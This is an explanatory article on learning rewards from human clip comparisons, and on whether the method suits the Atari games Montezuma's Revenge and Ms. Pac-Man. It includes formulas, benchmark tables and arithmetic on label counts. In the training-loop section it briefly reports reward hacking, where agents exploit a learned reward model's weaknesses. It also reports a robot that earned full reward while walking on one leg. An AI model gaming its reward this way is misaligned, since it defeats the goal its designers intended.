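# Learning from human preferences on discrete-action games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man

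## The method, the two games and the question

Preference-based reward learning is a way of training an agent when nobody has programmed a reward for it. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to predict a reward for each moment, and the agent then trains to collect as much predicted reward as it can. Most research on the method has used simulated robots, whose actions are continuous amounts, such as the torque on each joint. In video games, a player instead picks each move from a short fixed list. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, tested their own variant of the method on two robot tasks and left two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, to future work. Would the method carry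 over to these games? The answer could well differ between them, because the two games are very unlike each other.

The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game's screen, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In an Atari game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward, but many goals have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Somebody would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the goal will often produce behaviour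 that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues proposed a loop that later work, including the 2023 paper, has kept in outline. The loop trains two neural networks together, a policy and a reward model that predicts a reward for each moment of play.

1. The agent plays, and the program records what it sees and does. The game's own points, the true score, stay hidden from it.
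2. The program draws pairs of clips from the recordings. A clip lasts one to two seconds, and the two clips of a pair usually start from different situations.
3. A labeller watches both clips and answers that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The program drops the incomparable pairs and stores every other answer as a label.
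4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions in place of the true score. Its play changes, and the new play supplies new clips.

These steps run concurrently, so the agent keeps playing while people answer. As the agent improves, it reaches situations for which the reward model has no labels. There it may engage in reward hacking, finding behaviour that earns a high predicted reward while the intended result gets worse. Christiano and colleagues found that new labels during training kept the agent from exploiting these weaknesses in the reward model.

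The method is attractive because it needs little human feedback. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and each experiment with real people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The labels covered less than one percent of the agent's experience. To choose which pairs people would judge, the program trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and selected the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

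Researchers often replace the person with a simulated labeller, a program that selects whichever of the two clips earned the higher true score. Such a program is cheap, instant and consistent, and it lets researchers test whether the method recovers a reward they already know. Its labels can't show how people would judge the same clips. Verma and colleagues used a simulated labeller for all the labels in their experiments.

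### From choices to rewards

How does a reward model learn numbers from answers that contain none? The link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the moments of clip A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

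Only the difference between the two sums matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

The program then adjusts the reward model to make the actual labels as probable as it can. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the labeller chose A, the reverse holds if the labeller chose B, and both are one half for a tie.

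A labeller might compare two clips of Ms. Pac-Man. In clip A she eats a row of dots, and in clip B she runs back through a corridor she has already cleared. Early in training, the reward model might predict rewards that add up to 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses A and 1.31 if the labeller chooses B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the network. If the model had already predicted a difference of 4 in favour of A, a label for A would have given a loss of only 0.02 and barely changed the network.

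In this example, the loss for a tie is 0.81. That loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two sums are equal, so training on a tie moves the predictions for the two clips closer together. A tie therefore also provides information, though weaker information than a preference for one clip.

People make mistakes at a steady rate, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a ten percent chance that the labeller answers at random. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and stops any single odd label from dominating the fit.

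Adding the same constant to every predicted reward doesn't change the formula's probabilities as long as the clips are equally long, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to an average of zero before passing them to the agent. Each label also applies to a whole clip, so a single comparison can't show whether a clip was preferred for the dots, the direction of travel, or the distance from the nearest ghost. The reward model has to learn this from many clips in which these things occur in different combinations.

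In the general version of the method, the reward model takes the observation and the action as input. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave it only the last four screens, so a joystick move affected the predicted reward only through its visible effects.

### Two unlike games

Both games ran on the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and researchers run them in an emulator. The agent sees the screen as pixels and chooses from 18 discrete actions, each a combination of joystick direction and button. In the usual set-up, it chooses an action every fourth frame, or about 15 times a second, so a clip of one to two seconds contains about 15 to 30 decisions.

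Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game, published in 1984, in which an explorer called Panama Joe climbs and jumps through an underground pyramid. He starts on a ledge near the top of the first room. To reach the key, he has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder. Then he has to make his way back up to a door. A bad jump or touching the skull kills him. The key is worth 100 points and opening a door 300. Nothing else in the room earns points, so the maximum there is 400, which is the total *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in an experiment confined to that room.

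The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for collecting a key, which takes about 70 joystick decisions to reach, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026) in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. At 15 decisions a second, the player must go nearly five seconds without a mistake before earning anything, which is longer than any clip in the 2017 experiments. Researchers call such a reward sparse because most stretches of play contain no reward.

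The full first level has 24 rooms, some of them dark unless the player has found a torch. To finish it, the player must collect at least three of the four keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and pass through at least 15 rooms. The player earns extra points for collecting gems and killing enemies, but a player who uses a key on the wrong door may not discover the mistake until many rooms later.

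In Ms. Pac-Man, the player starts scoring almost immediately. The player steers through a maze full of dots, each worth 10 points, while four ghosts give chase. A few larger pills are worth 50 points and let the player eat the ghosts for a few seconds, earning 200 points for the first, then 400, 800 and 1,600. An agent that presses buttons at random runs into dots from the start and averages about 307 points a game, compared with zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

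Ms. Pac-Man is hard because the player has to stay alive and plan ahead. Dots are easy to collect until ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor. A good player saves a power pill until several ghosts are near, and clears the dangerous corners while there is still a way out. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) tests on the game because the ghosts move unpredictably, so the same play leads to widely varying results.

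*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists Ms. Pac-Man among "hard exploration" games, the category that most people associate with Montezuma's Revenge. The label is partly justified, since an agent that grabs the nearest dot may never discover the more valuable habit of luring ghosts towards a pill. But the agent does discover without help that dots are good. That early progress is what matters for preference-based reward learning, because a labeller can only compare what the agent has already done. Two random clips of Ms. Pac-Man will often differ in the number of dots eaten, while two from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge will almost always both show the agent failing to reach the key.

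### How well agents play when they see the score

The contrast is clear in the results of agents trained on the true score. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists scores for several of these agents after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 307 |
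| Human reference | 4,753 | 6,952 |
| DQN | 0 | 3,432 |
| Rainbow | 500 | 3,989 |
| BTR | 0 | 10,081 |
| BTR with RISE | 0 | 12,923 |
| DreamerV3 | 1,852 | 24,079 |
| MEME | 2,890 | 25,159 |

DQN was the first agent to learn Atari games from raw pixels with a deep neural network, and Rainbow and BTR (Beyond The Rainbow) are its successors. Clark and colleagues propose adding RISE, a form of memory that takes little compute and covers the last 160 observations. It raises BTR's score in Ms. Pac-Man by more than a quarter but leaves it at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent can therefore score nearly twice the human reference in Ms. Pac-Man without ever picking up the key in Montezuma's Revenge. DreamerV3, which trains inside a learned model of the game, and MEME, a 2023 agent that also has a memory, score above zero in Montezuma's Revenge, but well below the human reference.

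The newest result, from Lintunen and Machado's agent Wayfarer, comes closer. Wayfarer discovers short skills on its own, such as going right and down a ladder, and can then choose a whole skill as a single decision. It reaches the key in a handful of these decisions. Over five runs of 200 million frames, its mean score in Montezuma's Revenge was 4,187, below the human reference, and its median was 5,108, above it. In the same comparison, DreamerV3's mean was 1,829 and Rainbow's was 40. Rainbow's score in the table is 500, which shows how much a single lucky or unlucky run can move these averages. Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games chosen because progress on them had been slow over the years, and these did not include Ms. Pac-Man.

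Other researchers keep the actions unchanged and reward the agent for exploring. Hou and colleagues give it a bonus whenever it gets better at predicting what happens next. Their agent reached a non-trivial score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while an agent given an older bonus for unfamiliar screens needed 50 million.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Montezuma's Revenge was already a problem for DQN in 2013 because of its long stretches without reward. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs announced in 2018, scored far above the human reference. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, restored the emulator to one of them, and explored from there. Restoring the emulator, which a human player cannot do, meant that it never had to repeat a dangerous route to get back. In 2020, Agent57 succeeded at all 57 games of the standard Atari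 collection, including Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man.

The true score is enough for strong play at Ms. Pac-Man, but at Montezuma's Revenge it is enough only when combined with some special way of exploring. A reward model that reproduced the true score perfectly would leave the agent with the same exploration problem. Christiano and colleagues noted that human labels could provide a more helpful reward than the game's own. For example, a person can prefer the clip in which Panama Joe gets further down the ladder, even if neither clip earned a point.

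### Where the question comes from

To get more from each label, Verma and colleagues added two terms to the cross-entropy loss, both of which use the large amount of play that labellers never see. They tested this on Quadruped-Walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and Sweep-Into, in which a simulated robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Both are continuous-control tasks, meaning that each action is a set of real numbers. They allowed up to 1,000 labels for walking and 10,000 for sweeping, on clips of 50 steps.

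On Quadruped-Walk, the new variant matched an agent that saw the true reward, which reached a return of about 980. PEBBLE, the established method it builds on, reached about 400. On Sweep-Into, the new variant succeeded almost every time, while SURF, another method that uses unlabelled play, succeeded about 75 percent of the time. These results are not evidence about games, and Verma and colleagues do not present them as such. They say recent work had concentrated on continuous control, and they propose to look next at "explicit knowledge tasks in discrete action space domains", with Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man as the examples.

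They don't define the phrase, but an earlier paper from the same research group, with Verma and Kambhampati among its authors, makes the meaning fairly clear. In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) say that comparing clips suits "tacit knowledge tasks" and would be "highly inefficient" where a person could state the preference in symbols. Tacit knowledge is what people can apply but not spell out. Most people can tell a natural gait from a lurching one, but hardly anyone could write down the joint angles. Explicit knowledge can be put into a sentence, such as "take the key, then open the door".

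Soni and colleagues illustrate the explicit case with a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent has to bring a ladder to a target. It can make one from a plank or repair a broken one in a storage area, but the user wants it to stay out of the storage area. Saying so directly is quicker than judging many pairs of clips until the reward model learns the one thing wrong with the bad ones.

The user still has to give some labels, because the agent works from images and cannot at first recognise a storage area. Soni and colleagues' system shows the user single screens and asks whether the concept applies, until it can recognise the place for itself. These labels teach the system one concept, which it can use again for the next user.

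Montezuma's Revenge fits the explicit description well, at least in its first room. Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Creativity of AI*, describe the room by simple facts, such as whether the explorer is at the middle ladder and whether the key is still there. Walking from the middle ladder to the right one changes the explorer's position, leaves the key in place, and earns no reward. A planning program can combine such steps into a route. The experiment in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses just five facts, four for the explorer's position and one for the key. Here too, a function has to translate pixels into facts, and Zhuo and colleagues assume that one exists.

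Ms. Pac-Man fits less well. Anyone can state that the goal is to eat the dots and avoid the ghosts. But a good player decides when to turn back, which ghost to worry about and how long to save a pill without being able to give a rule, and much of this knowledge is tacit as the research group uses the term. Meanwhile, one of the robot tasks has an explicit goal, "sweep the object into the hole", so the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge does not match the one between games and robot tasks.

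There is also a tension in the proposal. If comparisons are an inefficient way to convey what a person could just say, we would least expect to need them on a task that depends on explicit knowledge. A test on Montezuma's Revenge would have to show that the agent eventually finds the key and compare the effort of labeling with the effort of telling the agent about the key.

A failure on Montezuma's Revenge would be hard to interpret. The agent has to choose from discrete actions, learn from pixels, and go without reward for long stretches, and any of these could cause the failure. The game's goal can also be put into words, so human comparisons may be the wrong tool for it. Ms. Pac-Man also has discrete actions and pixel input, but its rewards are plentiful, so success there would rule out the first two causes but provide almost no evidence about sparse rewards.

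## Where preference learning has been tested, and why mostly on simulated robots

Games were among the first tests of preference learning. Christiano and colleagues tried it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They used a different learning algorithm for each group because they thought any algorithm suited to the domain would work. The agents made progress on most of the games, though with 5,500 human labels per game, compared with 700 per robot task. The seven games did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations and tested this approach on a set of Atari games that included Montezuma's Revenge. The line of research that Verma and colleagues joined in 2023 turned to robots instead and still mostly uses them.

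### PEBBLE and its successors

That line of work began with *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which Verma and colleagues extended. *PEBBLE* changed two things about the 2017 loop so that it would need fewer labels.

The first change lets the agent reuse its experience. Christiano and colleagues' algorithms learn only from the current policy's play and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past play and learns from it many times. Because the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change.

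The other change concerns what happens before the first label. A new agent moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a labeller little to choose between. PEBBLE starts with a period of exploration in which the agent earns a bonus for being somewhere unfamiliar:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert.$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's current state, written as a list of numbers, and $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest stored state. The bonus grows with the distance between them, so the agent has tried a variety of movements by the time of the first comparison.

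Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks and six robot arm tasks. With 1,400 labels from a simulated labeller, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on the walking and running tasks. Their updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

They also labelled some clips themselves. With 50 labels they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had needed 900. With 200 labels they retrained a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum programmed reward while walking on one.

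Later in 2021, all three researchers helped produce *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a standard set of tests with four robot tasks and simulated labellers that make human-like errors. One labeller flips ten percent of its answers, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful person might. Others can skip a pair or call a tie. Wrong answers often made both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method perform much worse. On the four-legged walking task, labellers that could skip or call ties were more useful than one that always picked the higher-scoring clip.

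Three extensions of PEBBLE followed in 2022. SURF creates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions. RUNE sends the agent to places where several reward models' predictions differ. Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimates of future reward fit the labels.

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) compared all three with another extension, Hindsight PRIOR, which estimates which moments in a labelled clip led to the preference. They train a second network, a world model, to predict what happens next in a clip, and record how much attention it pays to each earlier moment. The reward model then learns to divide its total predicted reward for the clip among those moments in the same proportions. If it predicts a total of 6, and a quarter of the attention falls on one moment, the target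 for that moment is 1.5.

On six robot-arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 66 percent of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56 percent for PEBBLE. On three walking and running tasks, it averaged 59 percent of that agent's return, compared with 48 percent for PEBBLE. But the attention targets could not replace the labels, and the agent learned nothing useful when Verma and Metcalf gave those targets overwhelming weight.

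The Hindsight PRIOR paper also includes an illustration from Montezuma's Revenge. Verma and Metcalf had the explorer jump from a platform towards the rope, and plotted which earlier moments the world model attended to. The attention fell partly on the point of take-off, a sensible moment to single out. They report no preference labels or score for the game, and they do not expect the model's attention to match what a person wants. The illustration makes it plausible that the world model can find important moments in a platform game, but it provides no evidence that an agent could learn the game from comparisons.

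The world model came from Atari research, where it took in screens and discrete actions. Verma and Metcalf rebuilt it to accept joint readings and continuous actions.

Two methods from 2025 continue the pattern. *STAR*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, points out that the cross-entropy loss always favours a wider gap between the predicted rewards of the preferred and rejected clips, which makes the reward model overconfident when labels are few. STAR softens each label slightly, so that a preference counts as, say, 90 percent for one clip and 10 percent for the other, and the ideal gap becomes finite, at $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. It also discourages the agent from relying on actions it has rarely tried. On six robot tasks, STAR reached 94 percent of the performance of SAC trained on the true reward, against 70 percent for Meta-Reward-Net and 53 percent for PEBBLE.

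*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes comparisons easier by choosing pairs of clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot and in different directions. It also steers the agent towards places it has seldom visited that resemble those in preferred clips. Added to PEBBLE, these changes raised average success on six simulated arm tasks from 53 to 86 percent. The researchers also tested the method on four tasks with a physical robot.

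| Method | Tasks | Actions | Input | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 8 simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | People; program |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 7 Atari games | Discrete | Pixels | People; program |
| PEBBLE, 2021 | 9 simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program; researchers for extra behaviours |
| B-Pref, 2021 | 4 simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program with human-like errors |
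| SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, 2022 | Simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings; SURF also pixels | Program |
| Verma and colleagues, 2023 | 2 simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program |
| Hindsight PRIOR, 2024 | 9 simulated robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program |
| STAR, 2025 | 18 simulated control tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program for 6; people for 12 |
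| SENIOR, 2025 | 6 simulated and 4 physical robot tasks | Continuous | Joint readings | Program in simulation |

"Joint readings" here includes related measurements, such as the position of the object a robot arm has to move. For 12 of its 18 tasks, STAR learned from fixed recordings that people had already labelled.

The table covers only one family of methods, so it can't show what share of all preference research uses robots. But after 2017, every row has continuous actions, and nearly all the labels came from programs.

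### Why researchers stayed with robots

The B-Pref paper gives the clearest published explanation. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with joint readings as input and frequent rewards because pixels and sparse rewards "can cause additional issues". An agent that sees pixels also has to learn to interpret them, and an agent with sparse rewards has to find something worth rewarding. Either difficulty could hide the effect of a better way of using labels. Lee and colleagues called pixel inputs and sparse rewards an important direction for future work.

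This is a good reason to leave Montezuma's Revenge out of a benchmark, since the game has both problems. It's a weaker reason to leave out Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards are frequent. It doesn't justify avoiding discrete actions, which Lee and colleagues do not list among the difficulties. The robot tasks they selected happened to use continuous actions.

Later researchers had a practical reason to keep those tasks, since a new method is easiest to compare with old ones under the same conditions. Verma and colleagues chose their maximum number of labels to allow comparison with earlier results, and took many of their settings from B-Pref. Verma and Metcalf followed SURF's task set-up. Bai and colleagues used the public code for PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, while Ni and colleagues kept the original networks and settings. This habit probably also kept researchers away from games, because anyone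 who moved to Atari would have had to rerun every competing method there.

Comparisons between methods are not very stable, even on the same tasks. Verma and Metcalf tested PEBBLE and SURF on three walking and running tasks, and the STAR team tested them on the same three with similar numbers of labels. SURF scored higher than PEBBLE in Verma and Metcalf's test, 0.55 to 0.48, but much lower in the STAR team's, 0.55 to 0.70. Each team ran every task only five times, and they may have averaged their scores differently. Since the order reversed on the same tasks, it would be unwise to assume that either order holds on Ms. Pac-Man.

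The algorithms are another likely cause. The original version of SAC was designed for continuous actions, and so was TD3, which STAR uses. TD3 adds a small random amount to an action before estimating its value. This makes sense for a torque, but not for a discrete action like "jump left", which can't be changed by a small amount.

The obstacle is real but small. To judge a situation, SAC needs an average over the actions the policy might take there. With continuous actions it has to estimate this average from samples. With the 18 actions of an Atari console, it can calculate the average exactly:

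$$V(s) = \sum_{a=1}^{18} \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward after choosing it. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, encourages the agent to vary its choices. A version of SAC for discrete actions has existed since 2019, and Lee and colleagues note that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the learned reward. So although SAC made robots convenient to test on, the method could also have been tested on games.

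Other parts of these methods would be harder to transfer to Atari games. PEBBLE's exploration bonus depends on distances between states. For a robot, joint readings that are far apart usually describe different postures. On an Atari screen, four ghosts moving through the corridors may change more pixels than Ms. Pac-Man does by clearing a row of dots. Ni and colleagues mention one remedy, passing the images through an untrained network and measuring distances in its compressed output. Their own rule for choosing clips requires the position of the robot's hand, so a game agent that sees only pixels would need an equivalent.

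Computing time probably mattered too, although none of these papers gives it as a reason for avoiding games. Verma and Metcalf trained each robot agent for 500,000 or a million steps. The usual Atari run of 200 million frames contains about 50 million decisions, which is 50 to 100 times as many. PEBBLE would also have to recalculate rewards for a large store of screens. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, already consider this relabelling PEBBLE's main limitation.

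Robots also appealed to researchers because the goals of robot tasks are hard to program. Lee and colleagues mention earlier projects that needed accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened and thermal cameras to detect pouring. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say that control tasks are particularly interesting because they are often hard to specify. A natural gait is this kind of tacit knowledge, and the robot that walked on one leg shows what a programmed reward can miss.

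But most of the experiments in the table don't test this advantage. A simulated labeller relies on a programmed reward, so somebody has already turned the goal into a formula. For Christiano and colleagues' robots, the formulas were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. Researchers taught only a handful of behaviours with their own labels, and these are better evidence about tacit knowledge.

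### Pixels without discrete actions

Atari games combine image inputs with discrete actions, and one study from the same research group helps to separate these two difficulties. In *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) gave their agents images instead of joint readings but kept the actions continuous. They made blurred copies of the images in each labelled clip and trained the reward model to predict the same rewards for the copies as for the originals.

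The agents did better than PEBBLE on all three tasks: walking on four legs, sweeping an object into a hole, and Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They had 10,000 labels for sweeping and 1,000 for each of the other two tasks. This suggests that preference learning can work from pixels, at least with a simulated labeller and fairly simple scenes.

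Verma and Kambhampati's study leaves out discrete actions, though it could easily have included them. They used the version of Mountain Car in which the agent chooses any acceleration between −1 and 1, but the same software collection has a version with three actions: push left, push right and do nothing.

### Preference learning with discrete actions

Preference learning has also been applied to problems with discrete actions, although robots are common in this family of work. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2012 and 2014 that used small discrete problems, and Soni and colleagues used a simplified Minecraft, which is also discrete. Much of the mathematical theory that Kaufmann and colleagues review also assumes a finite list of states and actions.

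Kaufmann and colleagues describe BASALT, a competition set in Minecraft. Its organisers specify the tasks in ordinary language because rewards for them would be very hard to program, and people compare the finished agents in pairs. Entrants may train their agents by any method, including plain imitation of human players, so a good result in BASALT is not necessarily a success for preference-based reward learning.

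*Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on Ms. Pac-Man, but it uses "preferences" to mean constraints on the agent's policy, so it does not test preference learning in the sense used here. One constraint keeps the agent's choices varied, another stops the policy from changing too quickly, and two more keep it close to the play of one non-expert, who recorded six games. If the agent strays too far from a constraint, the program gives that constraint more weight.

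The agent in this experiment trains on the game's own score, and nobody compares clips. With only the first two constraints, it averaged about 2,495 points, compared with 1,686 for a standard agent without them. Adding the recorded games made it learn faster. This is evidence that demonstrations help in Ms. Pac-Man, but the experiment doesn't test learning the reward from preferences. Durugkar and colleagues suggest that people could also tell the agent to avoid the ghosts, which would be explicit knowledge as the 2023 proposal uses the term.

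Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are by far the largest exception. They produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that researchers can treat the model as a policy and each token as an action. The model chooses each token from a fixed list of tens of thousands, compared with 18 actions on an Atari console. Developers train these models on human preferences at a very large scale, so discrete actions alone don't prevent the method from working.

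Earlier text-summarisation systems are a smaller-scale example of this. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one that builds a summary by picking sentences from the original, so each available sentence is a possible action. It learns a simple reward from comparisons, then trains with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Language models are much less informative about the other difficulties of games. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the first comparison, so its answers are mostly readable and on topic, and two answers to the same question usually differ in ways that a person can judge. The labeller only has to steer an already capable policy, whereas an Atari agent learning from scratch begins by pressing buttons at random.

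The training loop for language models is usually different as well. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers generally do not keep refining the reward model as the policy changes, so they can work from a fixed set of labels. Some researchers also treat a whole answer as one action, so training does not have to connect a reward to a choice that made it possible hundreds of decisions earlier.

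## What calculation says about sparse rewards and discrete actions

What the reward model can learn from an agent's random early play depends mostly on how often the agent does something worth rewarding. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that frequency before any experiment.

### How many comparisons are informative

Suppose that a share $q$ of all clips contains some rewarded event, such as picking up the key, and that the labeller is a program that looks only at the score. If both clips of a pair contain the event, or neither does, the program calls a tie. The pair says something about the event only when exactly one of the clips contains it. For two clips picked at random, the probability of this is

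$$2q(1-q).$$

The full labelling schedule in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) began with 500 labels, each comparing two clips of 25 decisions. A pair is informative if exactly one of its clips contains the rewarded event. If an agent reaches the key by chance once in every 100,000 decisions, or nearly two hours of play, the probability $q$ that a random clip contains the event is 0.00025. The 500 pairs would then include about 0.25 informative ones on average, with a 78 percent chance of including none. If the event occurred in 30 percent of clips, as eating a dot might in Ms. Pac-Man, about 210 of the 500 pairs would be informative. Both values of $q$ are illustrative and were not measured in either game.

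At the lower value, the labeller has to judge about 2,000 pairs for each informative one. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, so finding one informative pair would take a person about two hours and forty minutes.

Making the clips ten times as long, about 17 seconds each, raises $q$ to 0.0025, so the opening labels include about 2.5 informative pairs. But each label then covers 500 moments, 250 in each clip, and reward-model training has to identify which of them mattered. Christiano and colleagues say that using clips instead of single moments kept ties from becoming a large majority of their data, though their games did not include Montezuma's Revenge.

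The formula underestimates how often pairs of Ms. Pac-Man clips are informative, because two clips that both contain dots will often contain different numbers of them. It also treats $q$ as fixed, but $q$ rises during a successful run. Once the reward model has learned that dots are good, the agent eats more of them and the clips become more varied. In Montezuma's Revenge, this cycle can't begin until the agent has reached the key at least once and that clip has been compared with another.

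All of this assumes a labeller who judges by the score. A labeller who favours progress towards the key can provide information long before the agent reaches it.

### Ties and wrong labels

The loss for a tie can never fall below a fixed amount. Write $P$ for the predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip A. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-P) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[P(1-P)\big].$$

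The product $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, where it equals one quarter, so the loss is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

A reward model that predicts the same reward for every screen gives a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.693 on every label, whether or not the label is a tie. Suppose one label in 2,000 is informative. A model that learns everything about the key can then reduce its average loss by less than 0.0004. A researcher watching the loss during training could hardly tell this model from one that had learned nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a loss close to the minimum is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good.

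Christiano and colleagues say that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. Hundreds of ties from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge would correctly teach the model that walking about and falling off ledges earn no points. But the learned reward would be the same almost everywhere, so an agent couldn't use it to decide where to go.

Labelling mistakes add to the problem. Suppose the labeller gets five percent of pairs wrong, the lower end of the range Ibarz and colleagues observed in their human labellers, and mislabels a tied pair by picking one of the clips at random. The table gives the expected numbers among 500 labels.

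| Share of clips with the event | Informative pairs | Informative pairs with the right label | Ties wrongly labelled as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 0.0025 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 0.025 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 200 | 15 |

In the top row, false preferences outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one. The two are equally common when the share of informative pairs equals the labeller's error rate. This happens when about 2.6 percent of clips contain the event if the error rate is five percent, or about 5.3 percent if it is ten percent.

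False preferences are random in direction, so with enough labels they would largely cancel out. With only 500, a neural network can easily fit them by predicting reward for something on the screen that happens to match, such as the position of the skull. The usual assumption that ten percent of answers are random caps the loss from any one label at about 3, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

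### Comparisons hide the size of rewards

A label records which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing it with a 100-point clip. More generally, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that more than one reward can usually explain a person's feedback.

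This matters when an agent has to weigh a possible gain against a risk. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove the point with an example that translates easily to Ms. Pac-Man. In that version, the best outcome is eating several ghosts, the middle one is eating a few dots, and the worst is losing a life. The labeller always prefers the better of any two outcomes. The agent can take a safe corridor, which always leads to the dots, or chase the ghosts, with an even chance of the best outcome and the worst.

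Rewards of 0.5 for the ghosts, 0 for the dots and −1 for the lost life fit every answer the labeller gives, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The chase is equally likely to end in catching the ghosts or losing the life, so it is worth −0.25 on average under the first rewards, and the agent should stay safe. Under the second it is worth 0.25, and the agent should go after the ghosts. However often the labeller compares these three outcomes, the answers cannot determine whether the agent should chase the ghosts.

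A less reliable labeller would help, because how often they pick the better clip can reveal the size of the difference in reward. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, they pick the better clip 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1, and 88 percent of the time when it is 2. The program can use these frequencies only if it has been given the rule that relates them to differences in reward. Wang and colleagues show that without this rule, even exact frequencies are not always enough to determine the best action.

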